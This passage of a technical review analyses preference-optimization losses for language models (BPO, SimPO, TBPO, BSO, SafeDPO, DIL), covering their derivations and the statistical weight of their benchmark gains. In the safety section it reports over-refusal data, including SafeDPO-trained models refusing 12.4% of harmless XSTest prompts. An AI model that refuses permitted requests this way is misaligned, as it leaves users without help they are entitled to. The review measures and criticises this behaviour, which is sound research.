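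Even the second step changes more than the weighting of pairs. If d is the difference between SimPO's two length-adjusted terms and γ is its required lead, SimPO's loss is log(1 + exp(−(d − γ))), and its minimum depends on γ. With λ = −0.5 the loss becomes

exp(−(d − γ)/2) = exp(γ/2) · exp(−d/2).

γ now appears only in a constant factor, and Kim and colleagues also rescaled the loss to compensate for its different starting size. This form of BPO is therefore SimPO with an exponential loss and no required lead, apart from their clipping of extreme ratios. In at least some runs they mixed in the logistic loss, which would restore part of γ's effect. The gain could come from the new generator or from weakening γ, and a run of ordinary SimPO with γ = 0 would help distinguish these explanations.

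None of these gains is large compared with the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues report a standard error of 1.5 points for BPO's raw win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. If SimPO's error is similar and independent, the difference between the two methods has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The raw gain of 4.0 points is then about 1.9 standard errors, and the length-controlled gain of 2.2 points is about one, assuming similar precision. For a gain of 2.2 points to equal two standard errors, the benchmark would need roughly 3,000 prompts, although comparing the models prompt by prompt could reduce that number.

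On Arena-Hard, the 95% interval for BPO runs from 35.5% to 39.7%, which includes SimPO's 36.5%. Treating the 500 prompts as simple wins and losses would give an interval about twice as wide.

These intervals cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs. That variation matters because Kim and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the SimPO and f-PO papers, so the gap between BPO and SimPO also includes any difference between the two teams' hardware, software and tuning. Kim and colleagues did use SimPO's decoding settings and, for the comparison in the table, the same training data.

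They repeated the test with Mistral-7B. With DPO's ratio, the new generator raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%, a gain of about two standard errors. This is the best benchmark evidence for the generator itself, though the DPO score again comes from the SimPO paper. With SimPO's ratio, the length-controlled rate rose from 21.5% to 23.7%, but the raw win rate (20.8% to 20.9%) and the Arena-Hard score (16.6% to 16.9%) barely changed. BPO's answers were about 7% shorter, so the improvement here is that it won about as often with less text.

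### Reruns by other researchers

*TokenRatio* includes an independent run of BPO with SBA as a baseline for a new method. It evaluated the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics that are scored against fixed answers, without a judge. BPO averaged 58.3 to DPO's 59.3 with Mistral-7B, and 65.7 to DPO's 66.2 with Llama-3-8B. These gaps are about 1.6 and 0.8 standard errors, calculated from the errors of the six tests, so BPO is not clearly worse, but there is no sign of an advantage. *TokenRatio* also found that BPO, like DPO, made a model's samples more alike than those of the fine-tuned model.

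This doesn't directly contradict the results of Kim and colleagues, because solving mathematics problems is different from writing answers that a judge prefers. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Two other recent comparisons leave BPO out. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ten existing preference methods, including IPO and SimPO, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses a similar list. The evidence for BPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 therefore still comes from the original runs.

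However, several groups have rerun SimPO and DPO, and their scores show how much AlpacaEval 2 results depend on the setup. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the same model and dataset as the main BPO test. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses that model with an older version of the data, while Qu and colleagues start from base models and do their own fine-tuning.

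| Length-controlled win rates from | Model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO paper, as quoted by Kim and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 25.9% |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 16.8% |

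The second row is the most worrying because SimPO scored less than half of what its developers reported with the same model and data, although it still improved on the starting model's score in the same study. This 28-point gap is more than ten times the gain that Kim and colleagues attribute to the generator. The third row is more reassuring, since SimPO's developers had reported 44.7% on the older data. SimPO's advantage over DPO ranges from 5.5 points in the first row to slightly below zero in the last.

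Tuning could explain some of this variation. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), SimPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%. When that study varied β, DPO had the highest single win rate, at β = 0.01.

The judge also varies. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* replaced the standard judges with GPT-4.1 to save money, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for some of its scores. Changing the judge can change the ranking, as *TokenRatio* found on 200 Anthropic-HH prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of 87.5% against the dataset's preferred replies, compared with 86.5% for the fine-tuned model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the fine-tuned model led 91.5% to 86.2%.

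### What the benchmarks still measure

The usual argument for AlpacaEval 2 is that its rankings agree closely with human votes. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* cites a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. But it is easier to get a high correlation across models of very different quality than to correctly order two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model that differ by 2 points.

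Length control removes only one of the judge's biases. Kim and colleagues show an AlpacaEval 2 answer from their BPO model, a long list with bold headings, and say the model's answers look more readable and structured than GPT-4 Turbo's. Readers may well like this formatting, but a judge that rewards it would give the same score to a model that had learned only to format its answers this way.

For current models, the fixed opponents are a bigger problem. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of 73.1% against GPT-4 Turbo. A 9-billion-parameter model probably achieves this by writing in a style the judge likes, not by being more capable overall. Stronger models have even less room to improve their scores, so the two benchmarks are of little use for comparing the best current models or testing whether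 a new loss would help them.

They remain useful for comparing losses on small models if one team trains every model, tunes β for each loss and uses a single judge. For dialogue and summarization, Kim and colleagues trained every model themselves and used a single judge, but they kept β fixed and tested on only 100 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, they had enough prompts to detect moderate differences but took the competing scores from other papers.

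## Token-level and safety-labelled versions

Two methods from 2026 keep the BPO loss but change the model ratio. Token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which *TokenRatio* introduced at ICML, uses a ratio for each token. Bregman safety optimization (BSO), by Nguyen and colleagues, adds a penalty for unsafe responses to the ratio. Each has an optimality theorem modelled on BPO's, but training minimizes a different loss from the one the theorem covers.

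### Comparing next tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each step can count as a decision of its own. Let s be the prompt plus the response so far, and z the next token. Let Q(s,z) be the expected reward if the model writes z and the reference policy finishes the response, and V(s) the average of Q over the reference policy's next tokens. At every prefix, TBPO's target policy maximizes the average of Q minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The solution has the usual form:

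π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(Q(s,z)/β) / Z(s).

TBPO's target policy differs from DPO's optimal policy. Suppose that A and C in the running example begin with the same token and B begins with another. The average reward after the shared token is (log 4 + log 1)/2 = log 2, which is also B's reward, so the target keeps the reference policy's first-token probabilities. At β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, while DPO's optimal policy gives 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. TBPO gives the shared token less value because Q is calculated with the reference policy writing the rest, although the trained policy would choose A four times out of five after that token.

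TBPO then assumes a Bradley-Terry model for tokens. The probability that the winner's token at step t beats the loser's is the sigmoid σ of the difference between their scores. The score is Q in TBPO-Q and the advantage, Q − V, in TBPO-A.

In DPO, the normalizer cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. Here the two tokens follow different prefixes, s_w and s_l, as soon as the responses have diverged. Z(s_w) and Z(s_l) then differ, and a correction factor remains:

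π*(y_w,t|s_w)/π*(y_l,t|s_l) = π_ref(y_w,t|s_w)/π_ref(y_l,t|s_l) × (preference odds)^(1/β) × w_t.

- In TBPO-Q, w_t = Z(s_l)/Z(s_w).
- In TBPO-A, w_t = exp(KL_l − KL_w), where KL_w and KL_l are the values of KL(π_ref ‖ π*) for the next token after each prefix.

For example, at β = 1, Z is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 after A's first token and 2 after B's, so w_t = 0.8 for the second tokens. Multiplying the preference odds of 2 by 0.8 gives 1.6. This is correct, because the target raises the probability of A's second token from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, and leaves the probability of B's at 1.

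The model ratio at step t is exp(−m_t) · w_t^β, where m_t is the margin for that pair of tokens alone. TBPO puts this ratio into the BPO loss and averages over the steps.

Neither version of w_t is directly available. TBPO-Q adds a small network on top of the language model's last layer to predict log Z(s), and stops that network's gradients from reaching the language model. *TokenRatio* gives the network's size and learning rate but not its training target. If the network is trained on the preference loss, it can reduce that loss by predicting high values for winning prefixes, without the policy improving.

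TBPO-A replaces π* with the current policy and estimates each KL term as u − 1 − log u, where u = π_θ(z|s)/π_ref(z|s) and z is a token sampled from the reference policy. The expected value of this estimate equals the KL divergence. One could also compute the divergence without sampling, since it is a sum over the vocabulary and both models already output a probability for every token.

*TokenRatio* says the two variants score similarly because they estimate the same correction. The corrections are the same only if the two prefixes have the same value V, as in the example. Otherwise, log w_t in TBPO-Q equals log w_t in TBPO-A plus (V(s_l) − V(s_w))/β, so the variants assume different preference probabilities for the same tokens.

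### One label for every token

Raters compare whole responses rather than individual tokens. *TokenRatio* relates the two by setting the probability that a response wins equal to the product of the probabilities that its tokens win. For example, if there are two steps and the first response's token wins each with probability 2/3, that response wins both steps with probability 4/9 and loses both with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, each response wins one step, which a single label on the whole response cannot express. Excluding those cases, the labels favour the first response by 4 to 1.

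Training applies this label at both steps. To justify this, the proof replaces an average over labels for the first t tokens with an average over labels for the whole response, but these labels have different odds. The odds for each token should be 2 to 1, but in the data they are 4 to 1. Leaving w_t aside, each token's margin therefore converges to log 4 instead of log 2. With T tokens, each margin converges to the log-odds of the whole response, so their sum is T times those log-odds, as in DPO with β/T. The loss is therefore not minimized at TBPO's target policy, even if the token-level Bradley-Terry model is correct.

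*TokenRatio* uses the same label at every step, so if an answer loses because of a mistake in its last line, the correct lines before it count as losses too. The paper says the labels are "not merely copied to every timestep" because each comparison depends on the prefixes, but the prefixes affect w_t and leave the label unchanged.

DPO has this problem as well, and TBPO hardly changes how the gradient is divided among tokens. At β = 0.1, a token whose log-ratio exceeds its counterpart's by 1 has a margin of only 0.1, and TBPO's generator (SBA with λ = 0 and s = 4) gives it a weight of 0.476 instead of the initial 0.5. The two methods differ more in how long they keep training on a pair, because TBPO's gradient remains large after DPO's has nearly vanished. With 100 such tokens, DPO's margin for the whole pair is 10 and its weight is about 0.00005. TBPO also divides by the number of tokens,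 so in practice it resembles a length-averaged loss that barely saturates.

When the two responses differ in length, the loss stops at the end of the shorter one. If a 100-token response is paired with a 300-token one, the last 200 tokens of the longer response get no direct training signal, even if they contain the reason for the label. The model therefore never learns from where the longer response ends.

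### TBPO's results

*TokenRatio* trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on versions of UltraFeedback for one epoch at β = 0.1. Besides DPO and BPO, the baselines include TDPO, which adds a per-token KL term to DPO, and TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by their estimated importance. The table gives the average score over the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests and the score on one of them, the GSM8K mathematics problems.

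| Method | Mistral average | Llama average | Llama GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 74.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| TBPO with w_t = 1 | – | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

The better TBPO variant leads the best baseline by about 2 standard errors with Mistral and 4 with Llama, calculated from the standard errors of the six tests. Leaving aside variation between training runs, which these errors don't include, the Llama result is stronger than any result in the experiments on BPO itself.

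The cause of the gain is less clear. Half of TBPO-A's 4.3-point lead over DPO with Llama remains when w_t is fixed at 1. That half combines several changes: the token-level ratio, averaging over length, truncation at the shorter response's length, and a KLIEP-type generator in place of the logistic one. *TokenRatio* reports only this generator setting for TBPO, so the results don't show whether the Bregman family matters here. Running TBPO with the logistic generator, and DPO with length averaging, would separate these effects.

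The other half of the gain, from w_t, is surprisingly large. In TBPO-A, the correction shifts a token's margin by β(KL_w − KL_l). At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 between the KL terms shifts the margin by 0.01 and changes the token's weight by half a percent. The KL terms may differ by more than that, or gradients through w_t may train the policy directly, but a difference between training runs could also explain part of the gain.

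In a robustness test, 10% of the Llama training pairs had their labels reversed. TBPO's averages fell by about 3 points, to 67.5 and 67.6, still above DPO's score with clean labels. None of the baselines were tested this way, so the result doesn't show that TBPO tolerates label noise better than they do.

Judged comparisons also favour TBPO. On the multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, TBPO-Q beat DPO in 73% of comparisons with Llama 3 70B as judge and 77% with a Mistral model. It beat TDPO in 66% and 68%. On Anthropic-HH, TBPO-A won 96% and 98% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred replies under two judges, and TDPO won about 90% under both. TBPO's answers were also shorter than the baselines', so a preference for longer answers does not explain its wins. Training took 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A, 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q and 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

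### A penalty for unsafe responses

Preference labels can reward harmful answers. When someone asks how to do something dangerous, the most helpful answer may be the least safe. BSO therefore uses data in which each response also has a safety label s, equal to 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response, so the optimal policy becomes

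π*_safe(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − C·s(x,y))/β).

Suppose A is unsafe in the running example, β = 1 and C = log 10. The penalty reduces A's weight from 4 to 0.4, so the probabilities of responses A, B and C become 0.118, 0.588 and 0.294, with B still twice as likely as C.

The labels still follow Bradley-Terry with the original reward, because raters judged only helpfulness. Dividing the optimal probabilities of the two responses and solving for the preference odds gives the model ratio

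R_θ = exp(−m) · exp(−C(s_w − s_l)).

Swapping the winner and loser changes the sign of s_w − s_l, which inverts R_θ, so the BPO derivation still applies. With enough labels for every pair, any generator then recovers π*_safe.

The logistic generator gives

log(1 + R_θ) = −log σ(m + C(s_w − s_l)).

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced this loss earlier. It calls the constant Δ and presents it as a safety margin, which trains the policy to separate a safe winner from an unsafe loser by more than the labels alone would. In BSO, the same term comes from the reward penalty. But SafeDPO applies the loss to edited data, where the constant has a different meaning.

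### Swapping and dropping pairs

A strict ban on unsafe responses corresponds to an infinite C. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that a finite value comes arbitrarily close if the reference policy gives safe responses a probability of at least δ. The optimal policy's unsafe probability is at most ε once

C ≥ r_max − r_min + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε).

In theory, the penalty C needs to be only a little larger than the range of rewards. For example, a penalty of about 6.2 is enough when the reward range is 5, β = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001.

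Training is harder because R_θ starts at extreme values. With C = 30 and one safe and one unsafe response, it starts at exp(30), about 10¹³, if the safe response won, and at exp(−30) if the unsafe response won. For SBA with λ = 0.2 and s = 4, the starting weights in these two cases are about 10¹⁵ and 100, compared with ½ for a pair with equal safety labels. The logistic weights are more manageable, at 1 and almost zero.

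Most pairs have only one label, which causes a second problem. Every sample weight is positive, so a pair with an unsafe winner pushes the model toward the unsafe response whatever the value of C. The penalty works only if opposite labels on the same or similar pairs outweigh this effect.

BSO therefore adopts SafeDPO's two editing rules:

- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
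- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

A large penalty would reverse the preference in the first case. In the second, both responses should have almost no probability, so their order hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues present the edit as a way to train with a moderate C, but the mixed pairs that remain all have a safe winner, and these are the pairs whose ratio starts at exp(C). They still have a weight of 10¹⁵ at the preferred setting of C = 30 and λ = 0.2. Training probably remains stable because the gradient's norm is clipped at 10. If a batch contains even one such pair, clipping shrinks the gradient from ordinary helpfulness pairs to almost nothing until that pair's margin gets close to 30.

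The optimality theorem no longer holds in its original form after the edit. In the edited data, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, so the data ratio for these pairs is zero, and no finite margin is enough to reach it. The constant C therefore no longer determines the probability left on unsafe responses. In the example, the target becomes 0, 2/3 and 1/3 for every value of C, including zero.

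The logistic generator has a different guarantee from the original one. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that the edited data give the objective for an infinite penalty, and that adding Δ doesn't change that objective's optimal policies. As the probability of unsafe responses approaches zero, so does the loss on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and the pairs with two safe responses determine the rest of the policy.

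The same argument fails for the generator that BSO uses. With λ at or above zero, the SBA loss on a pair with one-sided labels falls without bound. Every policy that completely excludes unsafe responses then has a loss of minus infinity, even one that makes C much more likely than B, so the loss can't distinguish a helpful safe policy from an unhelpful one. Early stopping and gradient clipping may still produce a good model, but that result wouldn't follow from the theorem.

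The edit also relies heavily on the safety labels. If someone wrongly marks a helpful answer as unsafe, the swap turns a correct preference into a wrong one, and the SBA weight then amplifies the error.

### Results with safety labels

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. They compared BSO with supervised fine-tuning, SafeDPO, SafeRLHF (reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models) and SACPO (which trains for helpfulness and then for safety). A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model determined the share of harmless responses. Both scoring models come from the group that released the dataset.

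BSO scored highest on both measures with both models, and its lead was smaller with Llama. DeepSeek-V4, judging the Llama models on the full test set, also put BSO first for both helpfulness and safety. The paper plots these scores but does not tabulate them. The text describes BSO's harmlessness advantage over SafeDPO with Qwen as slight.

They varied C and λ separately with the Qwen model:

| Setting varied | Values tried | Best | What happened elsewhere |
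|---|---|---|---|
| C, with λ = 0.2 | 5 to 50 | 30 | Little gain in safety at small C; worse results from 40 |
| λ, with C = 30 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | Gradual decline at 0.3 and 0.5; collapse at 0.6 and 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on safety pairs drowns out the helpfulness signal. Numerical overflow could also explain the two declines, which both begin where (λ + 1)C reaches 48. A mixed pair's starting weight is about exp((λ + 1)C)/4, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ at that point. Gradient clipping requires squaring the gradient, and the square of this weight, 3 × 10⁴⁰, exceeds the usual 32-bit limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸. At λ = 0.5 and C = 30, a setting that still worked, the squared weight just fits. The match may be a coincidence because the real gradient includes other factors, but logging the gradient norms would settle whether overflow occurs.

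The λ test includes scaled versions of KLIEP (λ = 0) and LSIF (λ = 1), but no logistic run at C = 30. SafeDPO is the logistic case, but the paper doesn't give its margin, so the comparison may involve two different constants. The paper also doesn't mention a validation set for choosing C and λ.

SafeDPO's original experiments suggest that the edit matters more than the margin. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Kim, Kim and colleagues obtained a high share of harmless responses from Δ = 0 up to Δ = 20, but helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. Adding the margin to ordinary DPO without the edit did not make it comparably safe. These results fit the theory better than BSO's results do, where small values of C barely improve safety, although the models and training settings differ.

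SafeDPO's experiments also measured excessive caution, which BSO's experiments don't. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of these, while the other safety-trained methods refused 1% to 4%. But all of SafeDPO's answers to the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 81.5% to 86% for the other methods.

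Human ratings raise doubts about the automated helpfulness scores too. Five annotators gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.43 and 0.868. Scores from the reward model and GPT-4 had not shown this large loss of helpfulness. The claim that BSO improves safety and helpfulness at once is based entirely on automated scores.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found similar drawbacks on a wider range of models. They fine-tuned eight base models, trained them on the same safety dataset and tested them on separate benchmarks for safety, over-refusal and quality. DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest methods but refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. In a run with Gemma 2, both also made the preferred responses less likely. A loss that depends only on the difference between two log-ratios allows this, because the difference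 can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned their own method but left the baselines at default settings, which may exaggerate its advantage. They did not test BSO, but its loss has the same weakness, since C and the generator change a pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient.

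## Learning the distribution of chosen responses

A margin loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. One alternative is to estimate a separate ratio for each response. This ratio is the response's probability under p+, the distribution of responses that raters chose, divided by its probability under the reference policy. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with direct imitation learning (DIL), which trains the policy to reproduce p+. Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO has the same target but uses unpaired labels.

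### A ratio that never exceeds 2

Suppose both responses in a pair are independent draws from π_ref, and let w(y) be the average chance that y beats a fresh draw from π_ref. If the two draws are identical, each wins with probability ½. The winner is y if the first draw is y and wins, or if the second draw is y and wins. Each of these has probability π_ref(y)·w(y), so

p+(y) = 2w(y) π_ref(y) and p-(y) = 2(1 − w(y)) π_ref(y),

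where p- is the distribution of the losers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the formula for p+ as the target of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. Since w is a probability, the ratio p+/π_ref can't be more than 2. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar bound for a policy that picks the best of N draws, whose ratio to the reference is at most N.

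In the running example, the chosen distribution is much milder than the reward-optimal policies:

| | A | B | C | Wins against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning, w | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.344 | – |
| Ratio p+/π_ref | 1.311 | 1.000 | 0.689 | – |
| Chosen distribution p+ | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.230 | 53.2% |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 56.7% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 61.1% |

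The optimal policy at β = 0.5 makes A 2.286 times as likely as the reference does, a ratio no chosen distribution can reach. The closest reward-optimal policy is roughly the one for β = 2, which gives probabilities of 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227. More generally, the chosen distribution is close to the optimal policy for β = 2 when reward differences are small, because w is then about ½ + (r − r̄)/4, where r̄ is the average reward. The ratio 2w is therefore about 1 + (r − r̄)/2, which is also approximately exp((r − r̄)/2).

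For long responses, the bound allows only small changes in token probabilities. If a 200-token response doubles in probability, each token's probability rises by 0.35% on average.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the chosen distribution beats the reference with probability ½ + 2Var(w), where the variance is over reference responses. Imitating winners therefore helps most when the reference policy's responses differ widely in quality. Even if raters applied a strict ranking without error, the win rate could not exceed 2/3. The chosen response is the better of two draws, and it beats a third only if the best of all three is among the first two, which happens two times in three. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on data relabelled by a judge model. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses gave about the win rate the theorem predicts, whereas RLHF fell well short of its own predicted win rate.

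### From imitation to a training loss

DIL starts by minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ p+). Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

−KL(π_θ ‖ p+) = E_πθ[log(p+/π_ref)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The right side is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the log density ratio as the reward r. Its solution is π_ref exp(r)/Z. Since exp(r) = p+/π_ref, Z is the sum of p+ over all responses, which is 1, so π_ref exp(r) is already normalized.

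The solution is of course p+, which was the target from the start. What the derivation adds is that the policy-to-reference ratio u(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) equals the density ratio at the optimum. We can therefore use u as the ratio model in any Bregman loss and train the policy directly, without a reward model:

| Generator | Loss |
|---|---|
| LSIF | E_ref[u²] − 2E_chosen[u] |
| UKL (KLIEP without the constraint) | E_ref[u] − E_chosen[log u] |
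| Logistic | E_ref[log(1 + u)] + E_chosen[log(1 + 1/u)] |

Each response enters through its own ratio, so these are not margin losses.

*How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) first presented this derivation for generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), a method for datasets of good answers without comparisons. GSIL uses the good answers as the numerator sample and the model's own responses as the denominator sample. It has the same motivation as EXO, which is that a policy of limited capacity should do better by minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ p+) than KL(p+ ‖ π_θ), which supervised fine-tuning minimizes.

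This motivation no longer holds after the switch to a density-ratio loss. In the UKL loss, E_ref[u] is the sum of π_ref · π_θ/π_ref over all responses, which is 1 for any policy. The loss is then 1 − E_chosen[log u], so minimizing it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Estimating E_ref[u] from fresh reference samples adds only noise. The LSIF loss minimizes the sum of (π_θ − p+)²/π_ref, which is not the original divergence either. All these losses have their minimum at p+, but a policy that can't match p+ will approximate it differently than it would under the original objective.

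So if DIL with UKL outperforms supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the improvement must come from some departure from this theory. GSIL, for example, departs from it by raising u to a power β, so its reference term is not constant when β ≠ 1. DIL departs mainly in its choice of reference samples.

### DPO as contrastive ratio estimation

Xiao and colleagues also fit DPO into this framework. Suppose someone shows us two responses in random order, one drawn from p+ and the other from π_ref, and we have to guess which is which. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that y₁ is the one from p+ are

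[p+(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] : [p+(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)].

Replacing each density ratio with u and taking the log loss gives −log[u_w/(u_w + u_l)], which is DPO's loss at β = 1. On this reading, DPO estimates a density ratio by contrasting a chosen response with a reference response.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) had already connected DPO to contrastive estimation. In its setup, one of K responses comes from the reward-optimal policy and the rest come from the reference policy. The task is to identify the response from the optimal policy, using rewards as soft labels. With two responses and all the label weight on the better one, the loss is the same as DPO's.

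Whether DPO imitates the distribution of chosen responses, p+, depends on how the losing response is drawn. If it were drawn independently from π_ref, the DPO loss at β = 1 would be smallest at p+. In a preference dataset, the loser is the response that the winner beat, so the same loss is smallest at the reward-optimal policy.

When both responses come from π_ref and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the chosen distribution is proportional to π_ref·w, and w is not proportional to exp(r). For A, B and C, the ratios are 1.90 : 1.45 : 1 for w and 4 : 2 : 1 for exp(r). Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data. That would be true if the chosen distribution had the form π_ref exp(r)/Z, but under these assumptions it does not.

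### Rejected responses as reference samples

DIL treats the rejected responses as samples from π_ref, which it needs for the reference term. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends DIL to multi-step tasks and states this assumption explicitly as y_l ~ π_ref.

Rejected responses actually follow p-. With p- as the denominator, minimizing the objective separately at each response gives u = p+/p- = w/(1 − w), which implies a policy of π_ref p+/p-. In the example, this gives 0.634, 0.333 and 0.175, which add up to 1.143, so the result is not a probability distribution. The total always exceeds 1 unless all responses are equally good, because the average of w is ½ and w/(1 − w) is convex.

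A real policy has to add up to 1, so it cannot match these ratios, and the generator determines the compromise. Minimizing the loss subject to the constraint gives the condition

h″(u)(p- u − p+) + c π_ref = 0,

with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For UKL, this means u = p+/(p- + cπ_ref) with c ≈ 0.118. The solutions are:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any generator, true reference samples (p+) | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.230 |
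| Logistic, rejected samples | 0.531 | 0.303 | 0.165 |
| UKL, rejected samples | 0.541 | 0.298 | 0.161 |
| LSIF, rejected samples | 0.570 | 0.289 | 0.141 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The choice of generator therefore changes the minimum even with unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. In BPO, by contrast, every generator has the same minimum under those conditions.

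All three solutions overshoot the chosen distribution and end up near DPO's policy. This follows from the same approximation as before. For small reward differences, w/(1 − w) is about 1 + (r − r̄), which matches exp(r − r̄), DPO's target reweighting at β = 1. In practice, DIL's losses are therefore closer to preference optimization than to imitation. They also lose the upper bound of 2 on the chosen-to-reference ratio. For a response that beats 99% of reference responses, that ratio is 1.98, but the chosen-to-rejected ratio is 99.

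This is easy to fix when both responses come from π_ref. Adding the formulas for p+ and p- shows that π_ref is an equal mixture of the two, so we can average the reference term over both responses in the pair. Chen and colleagues' noise contrastive alignment (NCA) does this. Its loss for a preference pair is

−log σ(β log u_w) − ½[log σ(−β log u_w) + log σ(−β log u_l)].

At β = 1, this is the logistic loss from the earlier table with the correct denominator, and it is minimized at p+. Chen and colleagues derived it with the reward-optimal policy as the target, but with noisy labels and one comparison per pair it recovers the chosen distribution instead. The same average would correct DIL's other losses without requiring more data. The known bound on the ratio would also help with Kato and Teshima's correction for train-loss hacking, which requires a constant below the inverse of the largest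 ratio, so any value below ½ would work here.

However, someone who wants a large improvement may not want the correction. In the example, the exact target wins only 53.2% of comparisons with the reference, while the UKL solution wins about 55.9%.

### When another model wrote the responses

Now suppose a different model, π_other, generated both responses, and let w be the probability that a given response beats one sampled from π_other. The chosen distribution is then 2wπ_other. Its ratio to π_ref can be arbitrarily large, because the ratio reflects differences between the two models as well as the raters' preferences.

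In the extreme case where raters choose at random, w is ½ everywhere and p+ equals π_other. Training with true reference samples would then make the policy copy the other model, even though the labels contain no information. With rejected responses as the denominator, p+/p- is 1 and the policy stays at π_ref. This substitution cancels π_other out of the ratio, which is an advantage if the other model is no better than the one in training. If the other model is much stronger, copying it may be desirable.

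For such data, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the winning responses, but this creates a different problem for the imitation view. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, π_ref already equals p+, so the true ratio is 1 everywhere and DIL's target is the reference policy itself. Any further improvement would have to come from the contrast with the rejected responses or from correcting errors in the fine-tuning.

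UltraFeedback is further from the assumptions. In the usual version, as the GSIL paper describes it, several models wrote four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and the loser was picked at random from the other three. Neither is a draw from π_ref, so the ratio's upper bound of 4, which would hold if π_ref had written all four responses, does not apply. If it had, the losers would also resemble reference samples more closely, because three quarters of all responses would be potential losers.

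In Zhao and colleagues' agent data, the chosen responses are expert demonstrations and the rejected ones are the reference policy's failed attempts. Treating these failures as ordinary samples from the reference policy is reasonable if the policy fails nearly every time, but less reasonable if it already succeeds at most tasks.

### Why the chosen responses lose less probability

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling likelihood of chosen responses in DPO to the method's focus on relative likelihood. NCA and DIL also constrain absolute likelihood, because u has to match the density ratio itself.

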